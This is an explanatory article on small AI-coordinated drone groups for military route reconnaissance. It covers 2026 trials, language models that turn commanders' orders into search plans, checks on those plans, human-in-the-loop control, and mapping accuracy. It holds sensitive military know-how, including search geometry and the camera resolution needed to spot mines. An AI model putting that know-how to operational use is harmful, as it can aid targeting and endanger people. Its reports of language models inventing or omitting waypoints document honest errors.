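# AI-assisted reconnaissance drones in military intelligence: how their findings and plans are checked and who commands them

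## What route reconnaissance asks for and what small drone groups do today

Route reconnaissance means gathering information on a road or path and the ground beside it so that a military force can decide whether and how to use the route. Soldiers do this on foot, from vehicles and from aircraft, and several armies are now testing small groups of drones for part of the work. The drones divide an area among themselves, photograph roads and terrain, and send back the images. Software can turn the images into a map and later into a proposed plan for the troops.

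Route reconnaissance with drones involves two plans. The search plan sets where each drone flies and what it looks at. The movement plan sets the troops' route, timing and alternatives. An operator gives the drones their tasks and monitors them, while a commander has authority over the mission and answers for its decisions. Before the commander acts on a finding or plan, a person with the power to reject it should check it against evidence, a step called human validation.

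### What a force needs to know about a route

The U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023) defines route reconnaissance as covering the route itself and all terrain from which an enemy could influence movement along it. The unit has to establish whether vehicles can get through and examine every built-up area and side road, as well as the choke points and ambush sites from which someone could watch or block a column. It also inspects bridges, underpasses and culverts, looks for fords near the bridges, finds ways around obstacles and contaminated ground, locates mines, and submits a route report. One platoon covers one route at a time, so the number of platoons limits how many routes a commander can examine at once.

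Area and zone reconnaissance differ from route reconnaissance mostly in the shape and size of the ground they cover. An area reconnaissance looks closely at one place, such as a town, a forest or a bridge. A zone reconnaissance covers all routes, obstacles, terrain and enemy forces between set boundaries, and it takes longer than any other kind. Commanders order a zone reconnaissance when they know little about the enemy or the terrain, or when fighting has changed the ground. Route reconnaissance normally happens as part of an area or zone reconnaissance, once the commander wants more detail about a particular road.

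The scouts' task also depends on whether the commander has already chosen a plan. In what the U.S. Army calls reconnaissance pull, scouts search broadly first, and their findings draw the main force along the path of least resistance. In reconnaissance push, the commander has usually settled on a course of action, and the scouts test the assumptions behind it. A washed-out culvert rules out one option among several during a pull, but during a push it may overturn a plan that the troops have already rehearsed.

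Army engineers condense their findings about the road itself into a single line. The format in the U.S. Army's *Engineer Reconnaissance* (2016) has six fields, and one of the manual's examples is 10.5/X/120/∞/OB/W.

| Position | What the engineers record | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Narrowest usable width on the route, in metres | 10.5, enough for two columns of wheeled or tracked vehicles |
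| Weather | X for all-weather, Y for limited all-weather, Z for fair weather only | X |
| Load class | A number for the heaviest class of vehicle the route can safely carry, usually that of the weakest bridge | 120 |
| Overhead clearance | Lowest clearance, in metres | Unlimited |
| Obstructions | OB for a slope of 7% or more, a curve radius of 25 metres or less, a ford, a ferry, clearance under 4.3 metres, or too little width for the traffic | At least one |
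| Season | T for recurrent snow blockage, W for recurrent flooding | Flooding |

The lowest rating of any section becomes the rating of the whole route, so one weak bridge sets the load class for the entire road. For anyone surveying roads from the air this rule has an awkward consequence. If $c_i$ is the rating of section $i$, then

$$\min_{i \in \text{seen}} c_i \;\ge\; \min_{i \in \text{all}} c_i$$

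So even when every measurement is right, a gap in coverage can only make the route look better than it is.

Engineers can work out much of the line with simple geometry. To measure a bend, they can stretch a tape between two points on the road's centreline and measure how far the road bows away from the middle of the tape. If $C$ is half the tape's length and $M$ is the bow, the radius is $R = (C^2 + M^2)/2M$. A half-length of 10 metres and a bow of 2 metres give a radius of 26 metres. The engineers must record a bend of that radius, but it is just too gentle to count as an obstruction. Overhead images with a reliable scale could supply the same two lengths. Engineers can calculate a slope from the heights of two points and the distance between them.

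Load class is harder to determine because it depends on a bridge's construction, material and condition, and on what lies under the road surface. Even the U.S. Army's ground teams may have to consult specialists elsewhere to classify an existing bridge correctly, so a photograph alone probably won't be enough. The Army distinguishes hasty reconnaissance, which collects only the essential facts, from deliberate classification, which qualified people carry out when they have enough time. Drones seem much better suited to hasty reconnaissance.

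Aircraft of any kind can rarely clear an enemy from the ground beside a route, cannot breach obstacles, and cannot fly in some weather that ground scouts can work in. The U.S. Army still treats aerial reconnaissance as essential when time is short, to find which areas are clear and to show ground scouts where to concentrate.

### One operator with several drones, and drones that coordinate

Small drones are cheap, but even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to a 2026 Economist article that The Straits Times ran as *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Armies would like one person to control several drones instead.

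One person with good planning software can send out several drones at once, each on its own task, without the drones needing any intelligence of their own. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, argues that most current systems work this way. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published in July 2026, he calls it "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation. In a swarm in the stricter sense, the drones exchange information and adjust to one another. If one drops out over a wood, its neighbours could cover the ground it had left without new instructions from the operator. A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm in this sense. Tollast points out that the drones in Chinese light shows fly entirely pre-programmed routes.

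Many steps lie between the two. At the simplest, the drones only avoid picking the same target or, in reconnaissance, the same patch of ground. People also define a swarm differently. Tollast describes one as collectively intelligent and able to react to new situations by itself. In a release by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of British Army headquarters gives a less demanding description of "true swarms", as robots that people command as collaborative groups. "Drone group" is the safer general term for several small drones with one task and software to coordinate them.

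Drones could coordinate equally well whether or not they need a person's permission to act. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts as a person watches and can stop it. For example, software that splits a search area among six drones might hold them on the ground until the operator accepts the split, or it might launch them at once and leave the operator to intervene. Dstl promises in its *Autonomy programme* that humans will keep "overarching meaningful control" of any AI system, a phrase that could cover either arrangement.

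Much of the early interest in drone groups came from the need to watch roads. Soldiers in convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan looked for signs of roadside bombs from gun turrets, where they were exposed to snipers. In 2006 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) flew small numbers of drones that continuously scanned for trouble using data from a computer on the ground. By RUSI's account, each experiment took weeks to plan, and the drones had too little onboard processing power to act autonomously. A study the next year predicted that nobody would reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. In August 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 drones at once, using a single ground station according to Tollast. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Naval Postgraduate School Fly 50 UAS at the Same Time* (2015) adds that they flew in two groups of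 25, managed by two operators. In October 2016 three US Navy fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake, California, and these flew as a group with no leader. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later took up larger swarms in its OFFSET programme. Tollast dates the easing of the limit on onboard computing to 2015, when the chip company Nvidia released a small processor that drones could carry and a new detection method, YOLO, more than doubled the speed of object recognition.

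### The trials of 2026

The best-described recent trial is the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026, which brought British, American and Australian soldiers to Salisbury Plain in southern England for three weeks. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) gives drone operator Lance Corporal Kai Smith's account of the basic cycle. Operators received areas of interest and mission profiles, then launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The drones flew to the location, software divided the sector among them, and they scanned it and sent images to the operator's device. They searched for possible targets among trees in near-continuous rain. Over successive missions, the teams refined the recognition models through repeated rounds of identification and confirmation, and they could retrain a model in the field and pass it to an ally.

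The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that two of the three weeks went on preparation and planning, and that the nations took turns flying real missions only in the third. The army counts data sharing as the biggest achievement. Information collected by a British group went to a British server, which passed it straight on to the American and Australian servers. Before a drone group took any action, the three countries also had to agree on what it could and could not do. Training the recognition models was slow manual work, which a drone pilot from the Irish Guards called "a mammoth task". In 2027 the army plans to combine real and simulated drones to reach the size of group it might use in combat.

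This is decent evidence that software can divide a patch of ground among six drones and get pictures back to soldiers in bad weather, but weaker evidence about everything after that. Both accounts come from the armed forces that ran the experiment, and neither gives the detection rate, the number of false alarms or how often an operator had to step in, although the Australian account mentions a final series of assessed missions. The task also wasn't route reconnaissance, and spotting a vehicle in a wood is a different problem from judging whether a culvert will hold.

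Britain has a second, longer-running effort. Dstl and its industrial partners built a Swarm Capability Test Bed of eight drones after trying two competing designs, one from BlueBear, a Saab company, and one from a consortium under Applied Intuition. The first phase ended in April 2026, according to the armed forces minister's answer to Parliament, reported by Forces News. Soldiers took over the test bed and had finished eight weeks of experiments by Dstl's September release, with more planned for 2026 and 2027. Dstl lists reconnaissance among the test bed's tasks. Its release also gives few results. It reports that the trials let the army judge how well the two designs did representative battlefield tasks, but doesn't include the army's conclusions.

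Smaller projects alongside the test bed are more directly relevant to roads. One is ANVIL, a computer-vision system that soldiers can adapt to new objects within 24 hours during search and reconnaissance missions. It is part of a kit now going to three army units, according to Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*. Another project aims to detect mines, which every route report has to cover. ADS's *Dstl trials AI-powered drones for rapid explosives detection* (2026) describes several weeks of work with an army bomb-disposal regiment and dozens of replica mines, during which the team showed it could quickly retrain its models for new kinds of threat.

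The 2026 groups of six and eight drones are smaller than earlier ones, which had 50 drones in 2015 and 103 in 2016. Janes reported that Britain had also flown 20 with three operators in an earlier demonstration. The 2026 groups do more than the 50 drones at Camp Roberts, which performed only basic follow-the-leader behaviours. Ordinary soldiers operate the newer groups, and the drones search ground and help to recognise what is on it.

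### Small groups in Ukraine

RUSI's Tollast writes that live trials have demonstrated swarms "to an extent", but that nobody has used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. An Economist article published in The Straits Times reports that several Ukrainian suppliers are already deploying swarming systems on a small scale. One system is Pasika, from the Lviv company Sine Engineering. Its drones find their own way to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator gives them targets. Another company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with three drones under one operator. The operator used a scout drone to find the target, and two bombers then attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25.

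Both accounts can be true, mainly because Ukraine uses so many drones that a few units flying groups of three would hardly show in the total. It uses roughly 200,000 a month, or more than 6,000 a day, according to the UK government's *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*. Definitions explain some of the remaining difference. A person who picks a target and sends two bombers at it is close to what Tollast calls single operator, multi-platform, and he would not call three such drones collectively intelligent. The press reports also rely on the companies and their customers. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard calls Pasika highly effective, which is some evidence, but he is one soldier describing a system his unit uses.

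The Ukrainian evidence on reconnaissance is even more limited, because the drone groups used there are mostly strike systems. In Swarmer's group of three, only one drone does reconnaissance, and a person directs it. Larger groups will probably have to wait for better radio. According to The Straits Times, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the mesh networks that drones use to share data are hard to scale up.

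## How an order becomes a search plan for several drones

Before a drone group takes off, a commander's order has to become a search plan. Suppose the order is to find out whether supply trucks can use a 6-kilometre road to a bridge. An operator or software picks the places on the map worth inspecting, such as culverts, side roads and the bridge. Each place becomes one or more waypoints, positions a drone must fly to. Software then divides the waypoints among the drones, puts each drone's share in order and sends the routes. If a drone fails in flight, the others have to search whatever it had not covered.

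Errors in the first steps are hard to notice later. If the list of places leaves out a culvert, the software can still divide the remaining waypoints correctly among the drones, and every drone can complete its route without anyone noticing the omission.

### Turning the order into places to inspect

In the 2026 trials on Salisbury Plain, operators received areas of interest and mission profiles, so people had already done much of this first step. Several newer systems give this work to a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can turn a written order into steps or code.

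In January 2026 the Pentagon launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a contest for software of this kind with up to $100 million in awards. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes the goal as an interface that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for many kinds of unmanned vehicle. Companies test their software live in increasingly difficult rounds, and those that fail a round drop out. In November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), but it plans to publish results only when the competition ends.

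At least two of the selected bids include an OpenAI model. People familiar with the contest said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). Several defence officials want a similar limit on generative AI in general, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which cites Bloomberg. A model limited to translation would still influence the search, because translating "check the road to the bridge" requires deciding whether side roads count and how far from the road to look, and those choices determine what the drones photograph.

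*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) takes an order through most of these steps for up to five drones. The operator writes one sentence, such as a request to check the houses because one might be on fire, and gets back the locations of detected incidents with the supporting camera frames. A language model at the ground station identifies which kinds of places are relevant, and a vision-language model, which also reads images, marks them on an older aerial map. A building gets one waypoint at its centre, but a forest or a stretch of water gets evenly spread waypoints, because a single central point would not take a drone across the whole area.

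The software keeps at most 15 waypoints. It also discards any answer in which several objects line up along one axis of the image at equal spacing, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model made them up. The operator sees the waypoints on the map before the drones leave. In the researchers' examples, a road counts as an object and gets one waypoint. One point may be enough to find a crash at a junction, but route reconnaissance would need points all along the road.

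Some designers restrict what the language model can write. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, a system in which the model writes only in a small language with commands such as take off, move, rotate and sense. The restriction cuts the time to generate a plan to under half a second, about a tenth of what unrestricted code takes. A short list of commands is also easier to check, although valid commands can still send a drone to the wrong place.

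### Covering everything, or only the likely places

A planner can have the drones photograph the whole area or visit only the places likely to matter. For full coverage, each drone flies back and forth in parallel strips. From a height $h$, a camera with a field of view $\theta$ covers a strip of width $w = 2h\tan(\theta/2)$, so flying higher shortens the search but shows less detail.

For an area $A$, a speed $v$ and a distance $d$ between the base and the area, $N$ drones need roughly

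$$T(N) = \frac{A}{w\,v\,N} + \frac{2d}{v}$$

The drones share the searching in the first term, but each must fly out and back in the second. The formula leaves out turns and wind.

A square of 2 km by 2 km divided into strips 100 m wide has 20 strips, or 40 km of flying. At 10 m/s, one drone needs 4,000 s to search the square and 200 s to fly 1 km there and 1 km back, a total of 4,200 s. Four drones flying five strips each finish in 1,200 s, including transit. That is 3.5 times as fast rather than four, because each drone still spends 200 s in transit.

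If the battery lasts 30 minutes (1,800 s), one drone can search for only 1,600 s per flight, enough for eight strips. It therefore needs three flights and 4,600 s, plus the time for two battery changes. The table shows larger groups, with whole strips and no battery changes.

| Drones | Strips for the busiest drone | Time | Fits one battery each? | If one drone fails at takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
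| 1 | 20 | 4,200 s | No | No search |
| 2 | 10 | 2,200 s | No | 4,200 s, does not fit |
| 3 | 7 | 1,600 s | Yes | 2,200 s, does not fit |
| 4 | 5 | 1,200 s | Yes | 1,600 s, fits |
| 5 | 4 | 1,000 s | Yes | 1,200 s, fits |

Three drones are enough if nothing goes wrong. A fourth saves 400 s, but its main benefit is probably that the group can lose a drone at takeoff and still finish without changing batteries.

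Adding drones helps less when the search area is a road than when it is a square. Suppose the drones have to cover a corridor 6 km long and 400 m wide that begins at their base and is divided into four strips. One drone flies 24 km in 2,400 s. Two drones each take one strip out and another back, and finish in 1,200 s. A third and fourth drone save no time, because any drone that searches the far end has to fly 6 km out and 6 km home. They would help only if some drones could start or land at the far end, or if there were side roads to search as well. The battery also limits how far along the road the drones can search. At 10 m/s, a 30-minute flight is enough for 9 km out and 9 km back, with nothing in reserve.

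Targeted inspection skips the strips and sends the drones only to chosen waypoints. It is much faster when the important places are few, but it misses the ground in between. On a road, waypoints work well for bridges and underpasses, which are usually on the map already. A fallen tree or a new crater could be anywhere, so the drones need to fly strips to find it.

### Dividing the waypoints among the drones

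Software can divide waypoints among the drones to shorten either the total distance flown or the longest single route. The second goal usually makes more sense in reconnaissance, because the search isn't over until the last drone has finished. If $L_k$ is the length of drone $k$'s route and all drones fly at speed $v$, the flight time is $\max_k L_k / v$.

UAV-SwarmAgent uses a rule to keep the longest route short. It takes the waypoints one by one, starting with the farthest from the base, and assigns each to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with it added. Suppose there are two drones, and a bridge lies 3 km north of the base, a ford 2.5 km south and a culvert 1 km north. The first drone gets the bridge, a round trip of 6 km, and the second gets the ford, a round trip of 5 km. Adding the culvert would lengthen the second drone's route to 7 km, but the first drone already passes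 it, so the first drone gets the culvert and its route stays at 6 km. Each drone then flies to the nearest of its remaining waypoints until it has visited them all. The rule is fast but doesn't guarantee the best possible division of waypoints.

An auction can divide the waypoints without a central planner. Each drone calculates how much a given waypoint would lengthen its route and sends that figure to the others as a bid. The lowest bid wins, and the drones repeat this until no waypoints are left. Han, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, contrast such decentralised methods with global assignment, in which a central dispatcher sets tasks, routes and timing together. The dispatcher needs current information about the whole fleet, while bidding drones need only local information and radio contact with each other. If drones bid only the added distance, one well-placed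 drone can win most of the waypoints while the others sit idle. To avoid this, they can bid the total length of their new route instead.

Either method can repair a plan when a drone fails. The software divides the lost drone's unsearched waypoints among the other drones, based on their positions and remaining battery. It should count a waypoint as searched only once the images have arrived, because a drone that crashes on the way home may lose its images. A drone that has only lost contact could still be flying its old route, so any replacement has to keep clear of it. Drones beyond radio range may also need planned meetings to merge their data, which lengthen their routes.

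Nguyen, Truong and Le (2026), in *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms*, simulated this kind of re-planning for a wildfire search. Whenever a new satellite image showed that the fire had spread, the ground station drew a new grid of survey points inside the fire's new boundary and divided them again among the drones. The drones reported their positions, battery levels and progress so that the station could do this. However, the fire's growth triggered the re-planning, and the results don't show how well the group would recover from losing a drone.

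### How UAV-SwarmAgent performed

Sautenkov and colleagues ran 255 simulated missions with one to five drones. In 244 of them, or 95.7%, at least one reported frame showed the incident. The maps were mostly satellite images of rural settlements, each covering about 1.4 km by 1.4 km. The researchers pasted in burning houses, wildfires, vehicles stopped at a junction and oil slicks. The three language models they compared did about equally well, with 41, 44 and 42 successes out of 45.

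House fires account for 210 of the 255 missions, so the overall rate depends heavily on a scenario in which the order already names the objects to check. The vehicle collision scenario is the closest to route reconnaissance. In it, the drones found the incident in 11 of 15 missions, the worst result of the four scenarios, though 15 missions are too few for a reliable rate.

Eleven missions failed. In five, the vision-language model placed no waypoint near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its onboard recognition model did not report it. In each of the five planning failures, the vision-language model placed at most 12 of the 15 permitted waypoints, and the researchers suggest asking it for more.

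A successful mission could still give the operator many useless pictures. The median mission produced 37 reported frames. Median precision, the share of reported frames that showed the incident, was 0.57 for wildfires, 0.68 for house fires, 0.74 for collisions and 0.95 for oil spills. At a precision of 0.57, about 16 of 37 frames would be false alarms, and a person needs time to review every frame.

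Mean flight time for the house fires fell from 505 s with one drone to 363 s with five. The researchers fitted a formula to these times, in seconds:

$$T(N) = 332 + \frac{174}{N}$$

This formula has the same form as the one for strips. Every drone spends 332 s travelling between the base and the area of interest, and the drones split the other 174 s among them. The formula gives 419 s for two drones and 390 s for three, slightly less than the 426 s and 393 s in Sautenkov and colleagues' sample forecasts for an operator. A fifth drone saves only about 9 s, and a group of any size can be at most 1.52 times as fast as one drone.

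The researchers also calculated how long full coverage of the same maps would take. One drone would need 2,432 s and five would need 719 s, which is 4.8 and 2.0 times as long as targeted inspection. Using five drones instead of one speeds up full coverage by a factor of 3.4 but targeted inspection by only 1.4, so a unit with more drones saves less time by leaving some ground unseen.

Planning, recognition and other software work added another 150 to 170 s per mission. On real drones, some of this work would overlap with flight. With this time included, total time didn't fall significantly beyond two drones. The formula is also unreliable for groups larger than five, because a different curve, with time proportional to $N^{-0.20}$, fits the data equally well but gives about 277 s of flight for 20 drones, compared with 341 s from the formula.

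These results come from a simulation with synthetic images and civilian incidents. The drones flew without wind, obstacles or battery limits. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether an operator would catch a bad waypoint. The researchers chose the recognition thresholds on the same maps they used for testing, and ran each configuration only once. Success on a contested road would probably be lower, if only because an ambush party tries to stay hidden and would be harder to spot than a burning house.

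### Checking a search plan before takeoff

Software can catch many errors in a search plan by comparing it with a list of required points and a few physical limits. In the wildfire simulation, Nguyen and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 divide the survey points, about 300 at most, among the drones. Their software then counted the points in the model's answer. If the count was too high because the model had invented points, or too low because it had left some out, the software added a warning to the instructions and asked for a new plan.

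Counting misses some errors. If the model drops the bridge and adds a point in an empty field, the total still matches. The published algorithm also shows no second count before the new plan goes to the drones. A stricter check compares the points themselves. If $S$ is the set of required points and $A_i$ is the set given to drone $i$, the plan should satisfy

$$\bigcup_i A_i = S \quad\text{and}\quad A_i \cap A_j = \varnothing \text{ for } i \neq j$$

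Every required point then appears exactly once, and no other points appear. A computer can compare two lists of coordinates almost instantly, so there seems to be little reason to check only the count.

The drones also have to stay apart. Han and colleagues write this as $\lVert q_i(t) - q_k(t)\rVert \ge d_{\min}$, where $q_i(t)$ is the position of drone $i$ at time $t$ and $d_{\min}$ is the safe distance. This must hold throughout the flight, because drones with widely separated waypoints can still collide where their routes cross. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) deliberately made such crossings likely by having language models steer ten simulated drones to distant places in a star formation, only 5 m apart. The most successful of six models completed 60% of its runs, and its drones had three collisions in ten runs.

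The software adds up each drone's flight time, including the trip home and a reserve, and rejects any route that exceeds the battery's limit. Han and colleagues list endurance among the conditions for a feasible plan, along with closed airspace, maximum speed and radio quality.

In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) keep the checks on height and boundaries outside the language model. The model proposes a list of commands, and fixed code checks each movement before it reaches the autopilot. The code blocks any movement that would leave the permitted area and changes a height that is too low or too high to the nearest permitted one. The paper presents this as a demonstration on one simulated drone and gives no success rates.

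An automatic change of height could leave gaps in a search by strips. A camera that covers a width of 120 m from a height of 120 m covers only 80 m from a height of 80 m. If the plan set the centres of its strips 100 m apart, flying at the lower height would leave a 20-metre gap between neighbouring strips. The software therefore has to check coverage after correcting the heights.

A search plan for several drones needs a sound measure of coverage. Iannoli and colleagues add up the areas of the circles of ground that the cameras see and divide by the area to be covered. This counts overlapping ground more than once, so ten drones above the same spot would score as well as ten spread evenly at the same height. A better method is to divide the area into small cells and mark each one as seen or unseen.

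A few systems turn the order into formal rules that a computer can check exactly. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a language model translates a written order into statements such as $F_{[0,60]}$, which means that something must happen within the next 60 seconds. One real drone, flying outdoors, visited every search region within that time, avoided the no-fly zones and reported a person waiting for rescue. *As You Wish* (2026) describes a mission planner for agriculture that separates formal verification from the software that carries out the plan, and adds an approval stage. Checking a plan against formal rules does not catch errors in the translation, though. If the model turns "the road and its side roads" into the main road alone, a plan that ignores the side roads will pass.

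Checking the written plan may not be enough even when the translation is right. In *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026), a language model wrote 293 programs for single-drone missions. Of these, 151 passed checks of the code and its apparent intent, but only 48 also passed a check of the simulated flight. Without the flight check, all ten radio-tower inspections flew at the wrong height or with strips too far apart, and all ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge.

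With both checks and up to 15 attempts, 88% of runs ended in an accepted program, compared with 34% for a single attempt. The share of correct programs is probably lower, because acceptance depended partly on another language-model check. That check judged the flight path from a text description, without separate code to check the geometry, and it wrongly accepted 3 of 12 flights that experts had rejected.

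### Why fixed code should do the geometry

An early version of UAV-SwarmAgent let the language model write its own code for dividing the routes and dispatching the drones. One model silently rescaled the waypoint coordinates before dividing the routes, which shifted every route. Counting the waypoints would not have caught this, because rescaling doesn't change their number. Sautenkov and colleagues then gave the model a fixed tool for dividing the routes, which it can call but not rewrite. The same waypoints now produce the same routes whichever model plans the mission.

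A language model can respond differently to the same order on different days, so engineers can't test it as thoroughly before use as a fixed tool that always gives the same answer to the same input. It can also fail at tasks much simpler than route planning. In one of the tests by Iannoli and colleagues, the drones collected humidity and temperature readings, and the model had to start irrigation if the average humidity was too low or the temperature too high. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 obtained all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. A single line of code would have applied the rule correctly each time. Both models are older than the ones in UAV-SwarmAgent, and newer models may do better.

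In the wildfire simulation, however, GPT-4.1 divided the survey points better than a simple fixed rule. Eight drones finished in under 25 minutes with its plan and in over 30 with the rule, and 12 drones finished in under 17 minutes compared with over 22. But the rule was easy to beat because it repeatedly picked whichever pairing of drone and point looked best at that step, without considering the routes as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 could invent, omit or duplicate points when it had 12 drones for a fairly small fire.

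Iannoli and colleagues used different standards of success for runs with and without a fixed planning tool, so their results may not be the second counterexample they seem to be. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20% of coverage runs with the tool and 100% without it. Without the tool, a run counted as a success if at least one drone took off and landed inside the area and nothing collided. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and switch off its motors. GPT-5.2 often failed at the landing, but another model, GLM 4.7, met this stricter standard in all ten runs.

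The broadest test of language models in this role is *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology. It set 1,500 tasks for groups of 3 to 30 simulated drones. The models could not see the scoring conditions, and they could see targets and obstacles only near their drones. The best system completed 70.3% of the tasks. It completed 79.8% in scenarios built around searching an area, but only 56.0% in those built around assigning many targets to many drones, which is close to the job of dividing waypoints. It met 82.8% of the individual conditions, so many of its failed tasks were partly done. A nearly complete search of a road may still be of little use, because the one bridge the drones missed could be the weakest.

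Han and colleagues recommend a division of labour similar to the one in UAV-SwarmAgent, in which the language model turns an instruction into tasks and constraints and an optimiser works out the plan. The model's output therefore still determines the list of places to search. Fixed code can confirm that the drones will visit every point on the list, but it cannot detect a missing culvert from the list alone. Where a road already has a map or an old engineer report, software could compare the waypoints with the bridges and culverts on record. If the list omits anything newer than those records, the drones may miss it unless the operator notices the gap before launch or the search plan covers the whole road.

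## How images become a map of the route, and where recognition fails

After the drones fly their search plan, software turns their photographs into a map of the ground's shape and a list of objects with their positions. People use the map to measure how wide, steep and sharply curved the road is. The list contains objects that a recognition model has marked, such as vehicles, craters and possible mines. Engineers can estimate the map's errors before a flight because those errors come mostly from geometry. It is much harder to predict what the recognition model will get wrong, because it can do well on ground that resembles its training images and badly on ground that looks different.

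### From photographs and laser pulses to a map

The detail in a photograph depends on how much ground each pixel covers. If a camera points straight down from height $h$, with a focal length $f$ and pixels of width $p$ on its sensor, one pixel covers a square of ground with sides of

$$g = \frac{h\,p}{f}$$

At a height of 100 m, a camera with 2.4 µm pixels and a focal length of 8.8 mm captures a patch of ground 2.7 cm wide in each pixel. If the sensor has 5,472 by 3,648 pixels, one photograph covers about 150 m by 100 m.

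A model can recognise an object only if it spans several pixels. A PFM-1 "butterfly" mine is about 12 cm long, so from 100 m it spans only four or five. From 10 m it would span about 44, but each photograph would be only 15 m wide, so a corridor 400 m wide would need 27 strips instead of three. Along 6 km of road, those strips add up to 162 km of flying, which would take one drone four and a half hours at 10 m/s. One strip flown at 10 m would still cover the road surface, so a group that can search the whole corridor for trucks may have time to search only the road for mines.

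To calculate heights, the software needs to see each piece of ground from at least two places. Drones therefore take overlapping photographs, and each one commonly shares about 80% of its area with the next and 60% with those on the neighbouring strip. The overlap costs flying time, because strips 150 m wide now lie 60 m apart and the same corridor needs about seven of them. The software then works through these steps:

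1. It finds distinctive points in each photograph, such as the corner of a kerb, and matches them between photographs.
2. From the matches it calculates where each camera was, which way it pointed, and where the matched points lie in three dimensions. It adjusts all of these together until the points fall as close as possible to where the photographs show them.
3. It compares the photographs again in much finer detail, which gives a dense cloud of points.
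4. It separates points on the ground from points on trees, roofs and vehicles, and fills a grid with the ground heights. This grid is the elevation model.
5. It lays the photographs over the heights to make an overhead picture with a constant scale.

The matches fix only the shape of the ground. Its size and position come from the drones' satellite positioning or from surveyed ground markers.

If two photographs are taken a distance $B$ apart, and a point shifts by $d$ on the sensor between them, the camera's height above the point is $h = fB/d$. An error $\delta$ in measuring the shift produces a height error of about $h^2\delta/(fB)$. For the camera described above, with photographs taken 20 m apart, a one-pixel error in the shift produces a height error of about 14 cm. The error can be far larger where the software can't find distinctive points to match, for example on fresh snow, still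 water or moving leaves.

A laser scanner measures heights more directly. It sends out pulses of light and times each return. A pulse that comes back after time $t$ has hit something at a distance of $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, and software uses the drone's position and orientation to turn that distance into a point on the map. The scanner works in the dark and on featureless ground. Some pulses also pass between leaves and reach the ground, so a laser can map the floor of an open wood where photographs show only treetops. In a dense wood few pulses get through, and the software fills the gaps with a smooth surface between the points it has, so a ditch in one of those gaps won't appear on the map.

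### What the map can measure

If each height in an elevation model has an independent error of typical size $\sigma$, the error in a slope measured over a distance $L$ is

$$\sigma_{\text{slope}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{L}$$

Independent height errors of 0.5 m at each end of a 10 m stretch produce a slope error of about 7 percentage points, which is as large as the slope that counts as an obstruction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of measurements on a flat road would show a slope of at least 7%, uphill or downhill. Measuring over 100 m cuts the error to 0.7 points, but it would average out a short, steep ramp.

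Height differences between neighbouring points in one map are often more accurate than the heights themselves, because the points share much of their error. If a whole map is 0.5 m too high, its slopes are still correct. Maps made by a group of drones can contain false slopes, because each drone may produce its own piece of the map. If two pieces differ in height by 0.5 m where they join, a flat road appears to slope by 5% over 10 m.

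The calculated radius of a bend is also sensitive to small measuring errors. In the earlier example, the bend had a bow of 2 metres and a radius of 26 metres. Measuring the bow as 2.1 metres would reduce the radius to 24.9 metres and make the bend count as an obstruction. That 10-centimetre difference is less than four pixels at the resolution in the example above, and the edge of a muddy track is rarely sharp enough to measure so precisely. A result close to a limit therefore needs a second measurement, whatever the resolution of the picture.

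| Property | What images or laser scans can give | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Distance between the visible edges | Whether the verge will carry a truck |
| Slope and bends | Calculated from the map | Values close to a limit |
| Overhead clearance | Height of a bridge or branch seen from the side | Thin wires |
| Damage | Craters, fallen trees, missing bridge deck | Damage inside a culvert or under the surface |
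| Bridge | Length, width, type of structure | Load limit |
| Soil | Ruts, standing water | Strength, which can change after rain |
| Ford | Width, slope of the banks | Depth and bottom, if the water is murky |
| Ground under trees | Partial heights from a laser | Whatever the leaves hide |

A sharper camera wouldn't resolve most of the items in the last column. Soil strength, like a bridge's load class, is hard to judge from a photograph, because two fields can look the same from above even if only one will hold a loaded truck. Someone has to test the soil, and inspect the bridge or find an old record of it.

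### How software marks objects and locates them

To mark a road or a river, a recognition model labels every pixel as road, water, trees or another category. It usually draws a box around each separate object, such as a vehicle, and gives it a class and a confidence score. The software reports only boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more real objects but also produces more false alarms.

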